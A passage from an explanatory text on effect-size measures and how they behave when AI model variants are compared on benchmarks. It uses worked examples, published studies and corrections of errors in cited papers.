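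But not all effects accumulate. Funder and Ozer acknowledge that people get used to a repeated stimulus and that the body and mind often correct for disturbances. Primbs and colleagues add that researchers who study unconscious bias have claimed, but not shown, that its small effects build up over time. Small effects are also hard to estimate. By Funder and Ozer's figures, a study needs just over 400 people for a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.10 to exclude zero, and about 1,500 for a correlation of 0.05.

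The values are useful for checking whether a result in psychology is plausible. In two experiments with 30 people each, students who had unscrambled words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. Funder and Ozer calculate correlations of 0.48 and 0.38, which would make the effect about as strong as the relationship between height and weight. They suggest that an effect this large should have raised doubts, and later attempts to replicate the result mostly failed.

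That check depends on knowing how strong effects in the field usually are. C's lead over A is equivalent to a correlation of 0.53, which Funder and Ozer would distrust in a psychology experiment. Between two AI variants, a gain of 5 points is enough to produce an effect this large when repeated runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the same distrust would be unwarranted.

### Thresholds from a field's published effects

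Another proposal is to calculate the thresholds from the results in each field. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, did this for CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. They used GPT-4o to extract statistics from the 1,692 quantitative papers published there from 2019 to 2023. In a check on 25 papers, the model missed about a third of the relevant effect sizes, but the values it extracted were correct except for two missing minus signs, which did not affect the results. Ortloff and colleagues could convert effect sizes from 599 papers to correlations.

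They calculated a median for each paper, giving more weight to tests with larger samples, and divided the papers' medians into thirds. The midpoint of each third became the value for small, medium or large. These values were 0.14, 0.27 and 0.61 for comparisons between separate groups of people, and 0.12, 0.32 and 0.72 for designs in which the same people tried every condition.

The values differ considerably between areas of research. These are for separate groups:

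| Area | Papers | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of CHI | 359 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Security and privacy | 89 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Virtual reality | 33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Interaction design | 17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

If the thresholds are lower bounds, a correlation of 0.30 is large in interaction design, medium in security and small in virtual reality. Some of these differences may be real, but a threshold based on 17 papers could change considerably if a few more were added. Ortloff and colleagues advise caution for the smaller areas and warn against using any of the thresholds blindly.

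The new thresholds are also inconsistent with one another. For separate groups, Ortloff and colleagues list a large effect as a d of 1.09 or a share of variance of 0.37, but a d of 1.09 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a share of only 0.23. The mismatch arises because they multiply by an average correction factor of 1.27 when converting d to a correlation, but use no such factor for shares of variance.

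Panzarella and colleagues reject thresholds based on the distribution of effects in a field, because the distribution shows only how common an effect of a given size is. An effect's importance depends on its consequences and costs, so its size relative to other effects in the field doesn't determine whether it is useful. In their invented example, an exercise helps employees focus for an extra 15 minutes a day. The value of the exercise depends partly on what it costs, what else would achieve the same result, and whether the task in the study resembles the employees' real work.

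The argument is convincing about importance. But researchers can still use a distribution of published effects to judge whether a result is unusual for its field, and to estimate roughly what to expect when they plan a study. Both uses require the published effects to be representative.

### How much published effects exaggerate

Published effects are probably not representative, because journals prefer significant results. Schäfer and Schwarz estimated the consequences by comparing ordinary studies with preregistered ones, in which the researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to choose the analysis that gives the most impressive result. In the strictest form of preregistration, a journal also agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, before anyone knows what it is.

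Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) drew 900 studies at random from nine areas of psychology, none of them preregistered. They also searched for every preregistered study they could find, and found 93. From each study they took the first effect that addressed its main question, and they converted as many of these effects as possible to correlations. The median correlation was 0.36 for the studies that weren't preregistered and 0.16 for those that were.

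A study with 80 percent power needs about 58 people to detect a correlation of 0.36 and about 304 to detect one of 0.16. Almost all of the gap between these two correlations came from comparisons between separate groups, where the medians were 0.34 and 0.12. When the same people took part in every condition, the medians were 0.38 and 0.31.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of preregistration, because the two sets of studies differed in other ways. Experiments made up 47 percent of the preregistered studies but 20 percent of the others, and more than half of the preregistered studies were replications. Schäfer and Schwarz also suggest that researchers may be more likely to preregister when they expect a small effect. However, a project that repeated 100 psychology experiments found a similar drop, from an average correlation of 0.40 in the originals to 0.20 in the replications.

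Schäfer and Schwarz calculated values for small, medium and large from thirds of the distribution, as Ortloff and colleagues later did. The table compares the proposals and applies them to C's lead over B, treating each value as a lower bound.

| Source of the thresholds for r | Small | Medium | Large | Label for C − B (r = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Medium |
| Funder and Ozer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Large |
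| Ortloff and colleagues, separate groups | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.61 | Medium |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, not preregistered | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.62 | Small |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, preregistered | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.41 | Medium |

The median preregistered effect would not count as small by the thresholds from ordinary studies. Researchers who set thresholds from a biased literature will therefore underrate the most trustworthy results in their field.

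### What better values could fix

Some of these problems have technical solutions. A field could base its thresholds on preregistered studies and convert every measure to one scale, and researchers could plan from raw differences whenever the units are meaningful. But even perfect thresholds would not account for the cost of a run or the harm from a mistake. Because of this objection from context, the labels fail as judgements of importance, whichever thresholds a researcher uses. The other objections are decisive only against careless uses, such as comparing labels from different statistics or planning every experiment for a medium effect.

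The labels remain a last resort for planning. A developer with an existing benchmark seldom needs them, because a few repeated runs give a rough standard deviation. This estimate needs some margin, since even if ten runs give a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.3. But it comes from the system under test, and the developer can combine it with a difference in percentage points that would justify switching variants.

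## What the variation means when the thing measured is a machine

In Cohen's examples with girls' heights, the standard deviation described how much girls of the same age differ, and measuring more girls would not have reduced that variation. An AI variant is a single system, so it has no such group. Its scores vary because it answers the same question differently on different occasions, some questions are harder than others, and it is better at some kinds of task than at others. Anyone who calculates d for two variants has to choose one of these kinds of variation as the standardizer, and that choice can affect d more than the difference between the variants does.

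### The same gain over runs and over items

In the invented example, C beats A by 5 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs is 4 points, so d is 1.25. Suppose the developer instead treats every graded answer as an observation, scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The standard deviation of such a score depends only on the success rate p:

s = √[ p × (1 − p) ]

This gives 0.49 for A, 0.477 for C and a pooled value of 0.48. The difference in means is 0.05, so d is about 0.10.

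By Cohen's thresholds, the gain is large when d is calculated over runs, but only about half the threshold for a small effect when d is calculated over items. The statistical evidence for the gain can still be the same. If the benchmark has 150 equally difficult items, ten runs produce 1,500 answers from each variant, and t is 0.103 × √(1,500/2), or 2.8. The t-test on ten overall scores also gave 2.8.

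Pairing the answers by item doesn't change d much. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the paired differences is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's answers. With one answer per item, the paired d for A and C would therefore also be about 0.10. For two variants whose success rates lie on either side of 50 percent, a d of 0.2 over items corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points, and a d of 0.8 to a gap of 37.

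Real items differ in difficulty, so repeated answers to the same item are not independent. Zhou examined 16 models that each answered 99 programming problems five times. Pooling the answers as if they were independent gave a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the resulting leaderboard could not be told apart.

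### Longer benchmarks give a larger d

A run's score is an average over items, and averages over more items vary less. If every item has the same success probability and the answers are independent, the standard deviation between runs is

s(runs) = √[ p × (1 − p) / number of items ]

Dividing the raw difference by this gives

d over runs = d over items × √(number of items)

Calculated over runs, the gain from A to C has a d of about 1.25 with 150 items and about 2.5 with 600, although neither system has changed.

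The simplifying assumption that all problems are equally difficult makes d too small. In Zhou's data, the models got the same result in all five attempts on about 80 percent of problems, so only the remaining problems could change the score from run to run. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for 74 percent of the variance in single answers. Only the other 26 percent contributes to variation between runs, so the standard deviation is about half what the formula gives (√0.26 = 0.51). The table applies both assumptions to the same 5-point gain.

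| Items | SD between runs, equal difficulty (points) | d | SD between runs, difficulty as in Zhou's data (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,400 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 |

Temperature has a similar effect. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from differences between answers to the same question at 0.8. A developer can therefore raise d over runs by lowering the temperature, without improving the system, while d over items barely changes. The gain is limited because scores still vary between runs at temperature 0, where Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 points.

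The d over runs is useful for predicting how often a single run of C will beat a single run of A. With 150 equally difficult items, C wins about 81 percent of the time, and with 600 items about 96 percent. But this d mostly reflects how precisely the benchmark measures. Variation between repeated runs is like variation between repeated readings from a blood pressure gauge, the kind that Lenth warned against using as the standardizer.

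### The same problem in experiments on people

Psychologists who show many stimuli to each participant have the same difficulty. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. People responded about 16 milliseconds faster when they had first seen a similar string for 50 milliseconds than when they had first seen a dissimilar one.

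The usual analysis averages each participant's response times and calculates a paired d across participants. With 20 words per participant, d was 0.19, just below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. With 80 words it was 0.39, and with all 420 it was 0.87, which counts as large. These values rise almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of words, as d over runs does in the stylised benchmark. The reverse analysis, which averages over participants and calculates d across words, gave 0.18 with 20 participants and 1.24 with all 1,020.

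Brysbaert and Stevens recommend a formula by Westfall, Judd and Kenny that puts every source of variation in the denominator:

d = difference / √(variance between people + variance between items + variance of the effect between people + variance of the effect between items + remaining variance)

For the word experiment, this is 16.0 / √(10,032 + 1,900 + 28 + 20 + 22,129), or 0.087. The result describes a single response to a single word, so its expected value does not depend on how many responses the researcher averages. The equivalent for pass-or-fail benchmarks is the d of 0.10 computed over single answers.

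Brysbaert and Stevens note that the average d of 0.86 reported in a meta-analysis of one kind of word experiment holds only for the numbers of stimuli used in the original studies. An average of d values from benchmarks of 50 and 5,000 items would likewise depend partly on the lengths of the benchmarks.

### Prompts and judges

Adding test items reduces only the error that comes from variation between items. If a developer tests A and C with one prompt and one judge model, another reasonable prompt or judge might favour A, and no number of extra items would reveal it. For benchmarks scored by a language model, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces the error that arises when some judges favour particular systems. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggest that conventional confidence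 intervals should miss the true value more often as benchmarks grow, because the intervals narrow while the variation from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature does not shrink.

The same happens to d. Suppose that, across equally reasonable prompts, C's lead over A has a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5 points. The paired d across prompts is then 1.0, and if the leads are normally distributed, A is ahead with 16 percent of the prompts. A developer who used one prompt and 2,400 items would find a d of 5 or more over runs and would not see that the lead depends on the prompt.

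### Matching the standardizer to the claim

Which of these standard deviations is correct depends on the purpose. A developer can choose one by asking what should vary if somebody repeated the comparison.

| Claim about C and A | Standardizer | What else changes d |
|---|---|---|
| A new run of C will usually beat a new run of A on this benchmark | SD between runs | Number of items, temperature, noise in grading |
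| The gain is large relative to the variation in single answers | SD between single answers | Overall success rate, mix of easy and hard items |
| C is better on most kinds of task | SD of the gains across tasks | Choice of tasks, number of items per task |
| C is better whichever reasonable prompt or judge someone uses | SD of the gains across prompts or judges | Range of prompts or judges tested |

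For most comparisons on a familiar benchmark, developers can avoid choosing a standardizer by reporting the raw difference in scores. If they report d, readers can't interpret it without also knowing the standardizer and the number of items. Cohen's original kind of standardizer, based on the variation among people, applies only when the scores belong to people, as in a trial that compares the exam results of students taught by two versions of an AI tutor.

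### A d of −12 from a change of prompt

Runs of an AI system can vary so little that they produce effect sizes larger than researchers almost ever see in people. For comparison, Brysbaert and Stevens put the difference in height between men and women at a d of 2.3.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, used prompts to give teams of agents a personality. The "low agreeableness" prompt described each agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and cold, among other things. A language model classified what the agents wrote to one another as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgements. The communication score is the share that were questions, disagreements or suggestions, so it rises when agents challenge each other or make proposals instead of accepting them.

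On coding tasks, the average score of teams built on GPT-4o rose from 0.44 without the personality prompt to 0.93 with it. The standard deviations were only 0.042 and 0.037, so d was −12.39 (95% confidence interval −18.51 to −10.38). It is negative because the calculation subtracts the score with the prompt from the score without it. The table also includes the other models and Cliff's delta.

| Model | Communication score | Raw shift | d | Cliff's delta |
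|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 to 0.93 | 0.49 | −12.39 | −1.00 |
| Grok-3 | 0.44 to 0.93 | 0.49 | −6.92 | −1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.27 | −1.86 | −0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.16 | −1.17 | −0.43 |

GPT-4o and Grok-3 shifted by the same amount. Both had a Cliff's delta of −1.00, which means that for each model, every team with the hostile prompt scored higher than every team without it. The d for GPT-4o is almost twice as large only because its teams varied less. Once two groups no longer overlap, a larger d gives no more information about how well they separate. At a d of 4, the chance of superiority is already 99.8 percent.

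Keluskar and colleagues point out that the value is not a calculation error, and they are right to report the other measures beside it. But the scores vary little partly because each is a proportion of many classified messages. Longer conversations would probably shrink the standard deviation and raise d further, just as extra items do on a benchmark.

A small spread in scores also makes a modest shift look large. When Keluskar and colleagues replaced the hostile adjectives with neutral ones such as "direct" and "candid", GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.44 to 0.52. If the scores varied as little as before, that rise gives a d of about 1.8, more than twice Cohen's threshold for a large effect.

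The size of d was also a poor guide to consequences. On the coding tasks where communication changed so much, the average number of project milestones completed by GPT-4o teams fell from 10.9 to 9.5. The d for this drop was 0.51, with an interval from −0.35 to 1.46, which is compatible with no change. On open-ended research tasks, the same prompt cut completed milestones by two thirds, from 10.5 to 3.5. The d for that drop was 1.41, about a ninth of the d for the change in the coding teams' communication.

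### Ten leaderboards and a d across tasks

When a benchmark combines many tasks, an analyst can use a paired d to check whether one model's advantage is consistent across them, as Oh (2026) did in *Position*. Papers often call a model "state of the art" because it has the best average score, and Oh wanted to know how often such a lead is also sizeable, consistent and stable.

He took ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025 and compared every pair among the top 20 models (14 on two of them), with the two models' scores paired by task. Oh counted a lead as fragile if it failed at least one of three tests:

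- a paired d above 0.2;
- a higher score on more than 60 percent of tasks;
- a breakdown point above 0.2, meaning that the ranking survives until someone removes more than a fifth of the tasks, starting with those that favour the leader most.

He also applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired significance test that uses the ranks of the gaps instead of their sizes.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Average paired d | Pairs with d of 0.2 or less | Pairs with Wilcoxon p < 0.05 | Fragile pairs |
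|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 0.53 | 23% | 75% | 39% |
| LiveBench (varied questions) | 21 | 0.51 | 22% | 49% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 0.40 | 30% | 9% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 0.28 | 26% | 64% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 0.40 | 22% | 36% | 54% |
| TabArena, two classes (data tables) | 30 | 0.33 | 28% | 44% | 61% |
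| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 0.32 | 44% | 7% | 59% |
| TabArena, numerical predictions | 13 | 0.28 | 3% | 38% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 0.33 | 29% | 58% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 0.23 | 55% | 65% | 75% |

About 52 percent of all 1,702 pairs were fragile. On HELM MMLU, the share was 53 percent among the top 10 models and 20 percent among the top 60, as expected, since models near the top have similar scores. Lowering the required share of wins from 60 to 50 percent still left 35 to 75 percent of pairs fragile, depending on the leaderboard.

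At a d of 0.2, the gap is one fifth of the task-to-task variation, although Oh writes that it "only slightly exceeds" that variation. The gap exceeds the variation only when d is above 1. Cohen set his threshold of 0.2 for a d that divides the gap by the spread of scores within groups. If two models' scores correlate at 0.9 across tasks, a d of 0.2 on Cohen's measure corresponds to a paired d of 0.45, so Oh's cut-off for a small effect is much more lenient than Cohen's for such models.

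A fixed cut-off also means different things on leaderboards of different lengths, because chance alone produces a larger d when there are fewer tasks. If two equally good models differ on eight tasks only by normally distributed noise, one will still have the better average. Over many such pairs, the average paired d would be 0.32, 41 percent would fail the cut-off of 0.2, and about 4 percent would be significant by the Wilcoxon test. On the TabArena leaderboard with eight tasks, the average d was also 0.32, 44 percent of pairs failed the cut-off, and 7 percent were significant. Eight tasks therefore give almost no evidence that its top 20 models differ, even though more than half of the pairs pass the test for a meaningful effect. The same mechanism probably explains why, when Oh reduced HELM MMLU from 57 subjects to 7, the share of pairs that failed the cut-off fell from 23 to 9 percent.

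The low failure rate for numerical predictions on TabArena looks like another artefact. When a single task produces nearly all of the gap between two models, the paired d comes to 1/√(number of tasks), whatever the size of the gap. With 13 tasks this is 0.28, the same as the average Oh reports, and the values varied little between pairs (standard deviation 0.04). The errors on this leaderboard are in each dataset's own units, so one dataset with large numbers can dominate the average. Nearly every pair passed the 0.2 cut-off, but in 47 percent of pairs the leader won on no more than 60 percent of the datasets.

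Outliers can also make d smaller. With squared errors on TSFM-Bench, 65 percent of pairs differed significantly on the Wilcoxon test, but only 45 percent had a d above 0.2. A few very large errors inflate the standard deviation in d's denominator, while the Wilcoxon test uses only their ranks.

Size, consistency and stability, which Oh presents as separate properties, are related. If the gaps are roughly normal and there are many tasks, winning on 60 percent of the tasks corresponds to a paired d of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 0.2 corresponds to a paired d of 0.35. The three tests are then three cut-offs on the same scale, and the strictest determines the result. The data mostly fit this. On HELM MMLU, 35 percent of pairs failed the stability test alone and 39 percent failed at least one test, and with squared errors on TSFM-Bench both figures were 75 percent. Oh's broader conclusion,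 that a better average does not establish a consistent advantage, still holds, but the exact fragility rates depend heavily on the cut-off for stability.

### Omega-squared depends on which variants take part

Omega-squared has an additional problem, because the developer chooses the variants whose differences form its numerator. Suppose that the developer adds a fourth variant to A, B and C, a crippled version with its tools switched off. It averages 40 percent over ten runs, again with a standard deviation of 4 points. The overall mean falls to 56.75, and the sums of squares become

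SS(between) = 10 × [(60 − 56.75)² + (62 − 56.75)² + (65 − 56.75)² + (40 − 56.75)²] = 3,867.5

SS(within) = 4 × 9 × 4² = 576

ω² = (3,867.5 − 3 × 16) / (4,443.5 + 16) = 0.86

Omega-squared was 0.165 before the addition, when it covered three competitive variants. The value after the addition is also above the threshold for a large effect, but it reflects little more than the fact that an agent needs its tools. The addition did not change the d between A and C, which is still 1.25.

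Adding near-copies lowers omega-squared. If the developer instead added five rewordings of B, each also averaging 62 percent over ten runs, omega-squared would fall from 0.165 to 0.01. Many trivial variations can make the choice of variant seem unimportant even when the best one beats the worst by 5 points.

When a survey samples people at random, the spread between groups is a property of the population. Variants of an AI system are seldom sampled from a population, so an omega-squared for "choice of model" or "choice of prompt" has no general value that repeated studies could converge on. The exception is a random factor, whose levels are sampled from a defined set. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, prompts and runs may be random factors, while models may be random or fixed.

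The same caution applies to the share of variance attributed to chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that 11 to 34 percent of the total variance in its creative tasks was within-model, meaning that it came from differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. This is a good reason not to compare models on a single answer. But the percentages would rise if the models and prompts were more alike, and fall if the experiment included one very weak model, even if each model's answers varied as much as before. Similarly, a wider range of patch sizes could have made patch size look more important in the pathology study's ranking of settings.

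### Two tables that cannot both be right

*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can go wrong when a paper does not name its standardizer. It compares four agent designs in five business domains, including healthcare and law, but no agent carried out any task. The researchers generated 3,000 task outcomes from probability distributions whose averages and spreads they had set in advance, so the results are not evidence about real agents. The paper is still useful for checking effect sizes because it reports every agent's completion rate in every domain.

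Its ANOVA of completion rates gives F(3, 16) = 18.73, which implies 20 observations. These must be the domain-level completion rates, five for each agent. A separate table gives a d of 1.82 between the best agent, Hybrid, and the worst, ReAct.

The F statistic sets a minimum for the largest d. Multiplying F by its 3 degrees of freedom and dividing by the 5 observations per agent gives the sum of the squared distances between the agents' means and the overall mean, in units of the within-agent variance:

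3 × 18.73 / 5 = 11.2

For four means with a given gap between the highest and the lowest, the sum of squared deviations from their average is greatest when two means lie at each end, and it then equals the square of the gap. A sum of 11.2 therefore requires a gap of at least √11.2, or 3.35 standard deviations. The largest d cannot be 1.82 if it uses the same means and the same standardizer.

The ANOVA table is also inconsistent with the published completion rates. Its within-agent standard deviation of 4.7 points and F of 18.73 imply that the agents' means span at least 15.8 points, but in the domain-level rates Hybrid averages 88.9 percent and ReAct 79.6, a gap of 9.4. Recalculating the ANOVA from the 20 rates lowers the between-agent sum of squares from 1,248 to 249, F from 18.73 to 2.8, and omega-squared from 0.73 to 0.22. The p-value rises from less than 0.0001 to about 0.07. The printed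 sum of squares is almost exactly five times the recalculated one, which suggests that someone multiplied by the number of domains twice.

Even with the ANOVA corrected, several values of d are defensible for the same two agents:

| Standardizer for Hybrid against ReAct | Standard deviation (points) | d |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks, pass or fail | 36 | 0.26 |
| Domain-level rates within the four agents | 5.4 | 1.7 |
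| The same rates after removing each domain's average difficulty | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The reported 1.82 is close to the second row, so it probably uses the spread between domains. The paper labels it "large". Measured against the spread between single tasks, which are what a customer would give the agent, the same gap is a small effect by Cohen's thresholds. Hybrid completes 666 of its 750 simulated tasks and ReAct completes 595.

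## Measures for pass-or-fail, ranked and skewed scores

Cohen's d and omega-squared use means and standard deviations, which suit scores that cluster evenly around an average, but many AI scores don't. A single answer usually passes or fails. Judges often give ratings from 1 to 5, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. Costs and completion times tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that most tasks are cheap and quick but a few are so expensive or slow that they largely determine the mean and standard deviation.

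### Cohen's h for two success rates

The standard deviation of pass-or-fail answers falls from 0.5 at a success rate of 50 percent to zero at 100 percent. Cohen therefore used a separate measure, h, for the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The angles are in radians. The formula stretches both ends of the scale, where success rates vary less by chance. A success rate based on n independent answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, but after the transformation the variance is about 1/n regardless of the rate. Differences with the same h are therefore about equally easy to detect, and detecting one with 80 percent power requires roughly 15.7/h² answers from each variant.

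Cohen gave h the same conventional values as d, 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. His examples of a small effect include the differences between 5 and 10 percent, 40 and 50 percent, and 90 and 95 percent.

The table compares h with d over single answers and with the odds ratio, explained below.

| Change in success rate | Raw difference (points) | d | h | Odds ratio | Answers per variant for 80% power |
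|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.24 | 1,500 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.11 | 420 |
| 95% to 100% | 5 | 0.32 | 0.45 | Infinite | 80 |
| 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 23,000 |

A 5-point gain has an h of 0.10 when it starts from 60 percent and 0.45 when it starts from 95 percent. The second gain is much harder to explain by chance, but it is not necessarily worth more, because both gains produce 50 more successes per 1,000 requests.

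### The odds ratio and rare failures

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The *odds ratio* compares two variants' odds:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

At a success rate of 60 percent the odds are 1.5, and at 65 percent they are 1.86, so the odds ratio is 1.24. The number of successes rises by only 8 percent, but the ratio is easily misread as a 24 percent increase. Mitra's evaluation software reports the odds ratio for pass-or-fail outcomes, alongside d and Hedges' g.

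Suppose an agent deletes a user's files by mistake in 0.2 percent of tasks, and a new version does so in 0.1 percent. Both d and h are about 0.03, far below the threshold for a small effect, because nearly every task ends the same way with either version. The odds of a deletion have halved, so the odds ratio is 2. Over a million tasks, the new version would delete files 1,000 fewer times. Similarly, h was only 0.07 in the aspirin trial, although the odds of a heart attack were 1.8 times as high in the placebo group.

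A standard formula for meta-analysis converts an odds ratio to d by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π. For the file deletions this gives 0.38 instead of 0.03, so the same data can fall on either side of Cohen's threshold for a small effect, depending on how the analyst calculates d. The formula assumes that a pass or a fail results from applying a cut-off to an underlying continuous quality, and the resulting d measures the shift in that quality.

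A developer deciding whether to switch to the new version needs to know the raw difference, the number of tasks and how much harm a deletion does. The odds ratio isn't enough for this decision, because it would also be 2 if a success rate rose from 50 to 67 percent. It is more useful for predicting how a safeguard will work elsewhere. If the safeguard prevents half of all deletions, the odds ratio will be about 2 on any system where deletions are rare, while the raw difference will depend on how often that system deletes files. The developer can use h to plan the test, and would find that confirming the improvement takes about 23,000 tasks per version. With 1,000 tasks each, the developer would expect two deletions from the old version and one from the new, which is far too few to estimate any of these measures.

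The odds ratio also cannot be computed when a variant never fails, because the calculation divides by zero. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to each variant's counts. For a rise from 95 to 100 percent, this gives an odds ratio of about 12 with 100 items and 106 with 1,000, so the result mostly reflects the number of items in the benchmark.

### Ratings without a fixed scale

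*Decompilers* turn a finished program back into source code. That code is usually hard to read, but language models can tidy it up. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a human and a judge model each rated 20 pairs of raw and tidied code. Each preferred the tidied version in at least 18 pairs, but the judge's average gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Nearly all the disagreement was about the raw code. The human rated the clarity of its names 2.05 on average and the judge rated it 1.10, while their averages for the tidied code were almost the same (4.60 and 4.65).

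A measure based only on order would have given similar results for both raters. That makes it more robust, but it would also have hidden their disagreement. The paper concludes that developers should check a judge model against people on the size of differences as well as on ranking.

A t-test can still be useful when the steps between ratings are uneven. Kromrey and Hogarty (1998) simulated tests on five-point and seven-point ratings under 192 conditions. The t-test was the best at keeping false positives to the intended rate, but it was rarely the most powerful. The differences in power were often small, so Kromrey and Hogarty advise researchers to choose the method whose interpretation suits their question.

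### Cliff's delta and the Vargha-Delaney A

To calculate Cliff's delta, an analyst compares every score in one group with every score in the other:

δ = (number of pairs won − number of pairs lost) / total number of pairs

Cliff's delta runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when wins and losses balance. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, give an example that could describe ratings of two variants. The old variant's ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the new one's are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. When each new rating is compared with each old one, the new variant wins 17 of the 30 pairs, loses 5 and ties 8, so delta is (17 − 5)/30, or 0.40.

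The *Vargha-Delaney A* is the share of pairs won, with each tie counting as half a win. Here it is (17 + 4)/30, or 0.70. It extends the chance of superiority from the section on Cohen's d to scores of any shape, and converts directly to delta:

δ = 2A − 1

Delta depends only on the order of the scores. If the top rating were coded as 10 instead of 4, the difference in means would rise from 0.7 to 2.1 and d would fall from 0.73 to 0.58, but delta would still be 0.40.

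This makes delta useful when a few extreme values distort d. The invented variant D, which crashed in one run of ten, has a d of only 0.13 compared with A, but a delta of about 0.68. But delta would hardly change if the crashed run had scored 50 percent instead of 20, so it barely reflects how bad the failure was.

Cohen's d may not exist when the data have very heavy tails. Krishnamachari describes a common model of computing jobs, a Pareto distribution with a shape of 1.5, in which job sizes have infinite variance. The sample standard deviation then never settles on a fixed value, however many jobs the researcher measures. Real systems limit job size, but means can still be unstable, so he recommends also reporting the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles of completion times.

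*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, uses Cliff's delta as its main effect size for counts that include many zeros and a few large values. It also calculates a version of d after removing the highest and lowest 20 percent of values, and puts the ordinary d in a footnote with a warning that it is misleading.

### Paired scores and several variants

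For paired data, the *matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation* ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring their signs. It then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses:

r = (sum of ranks of gains − sum of ranks of losses) / sum of all ranks

Suppose a new agent finishes four of five tasks faster, by 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes, but takes 40 minutes longer on the fifth. The gains have ranks 1 to 4, which sum to 10, and the loss has rank 5. The correlation is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33 in the new agent's favour, even though the agent is 6 minutes slower on average. A user who wants most tasks to finish sooner might prefer the new agent, but a company that pays for computing time by the minute needs the mean, even when the data are very skewed.

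The significance test for this measure, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, assumes that the differences are roughly symmetric around their centre, as Krishnamachari points out, but these differences are not symmetric. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, by Fiel Peres, uses a ten-point pain scale to illustrate a further problem with ratings. Ranking the differences treats a change from 4 to 5 as equal to a change from 8 to 9, an assumption that rank methods were supposed to avoid. Meissel and Yao describe a simpler alternative, the share of pairs that improved minus the share that got worse. For the five tasks, it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

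With three or more variants, analysts can calculate shares of variance from ranks, usually after a Kruskal-Wallis test, the rank-based counterpart of ANOVA. In an ordinary ANOVA, epsilon-squared is corrected for bias and is therefore smaller than eta-squared. The rank-based measures with these names have the opposite order. In an example from Fiel Peres with three groups of ten people, "ordinal eta-squared" is 0.237 and "ordinal epsilon-squared" is 0.290. Fiel Peres mentions a suggestion that someone accidentally switched the formulas, and the algebra supports it, because ordinal epsilon-squared equals the uncorrected eta-squared of the ranks. Analysts who choose ordinal epsilon-squared to avoid bias therefore get the biased version.

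### Where 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 come from

Many papers call a Cliff's delta negligible below 0.147, small from 0.147 to 0.33, medium from 0.33 to 0.474, and large above that. *Efficient Effect Size Computation* (Torchiano, 2020), the manual for an R package, credits these cut-offs to a 2006 conference paper by Romano and colleagues. The package returns the matching label with every delta it calculates. *The Dice Roll Method* uses the same cut-offs.

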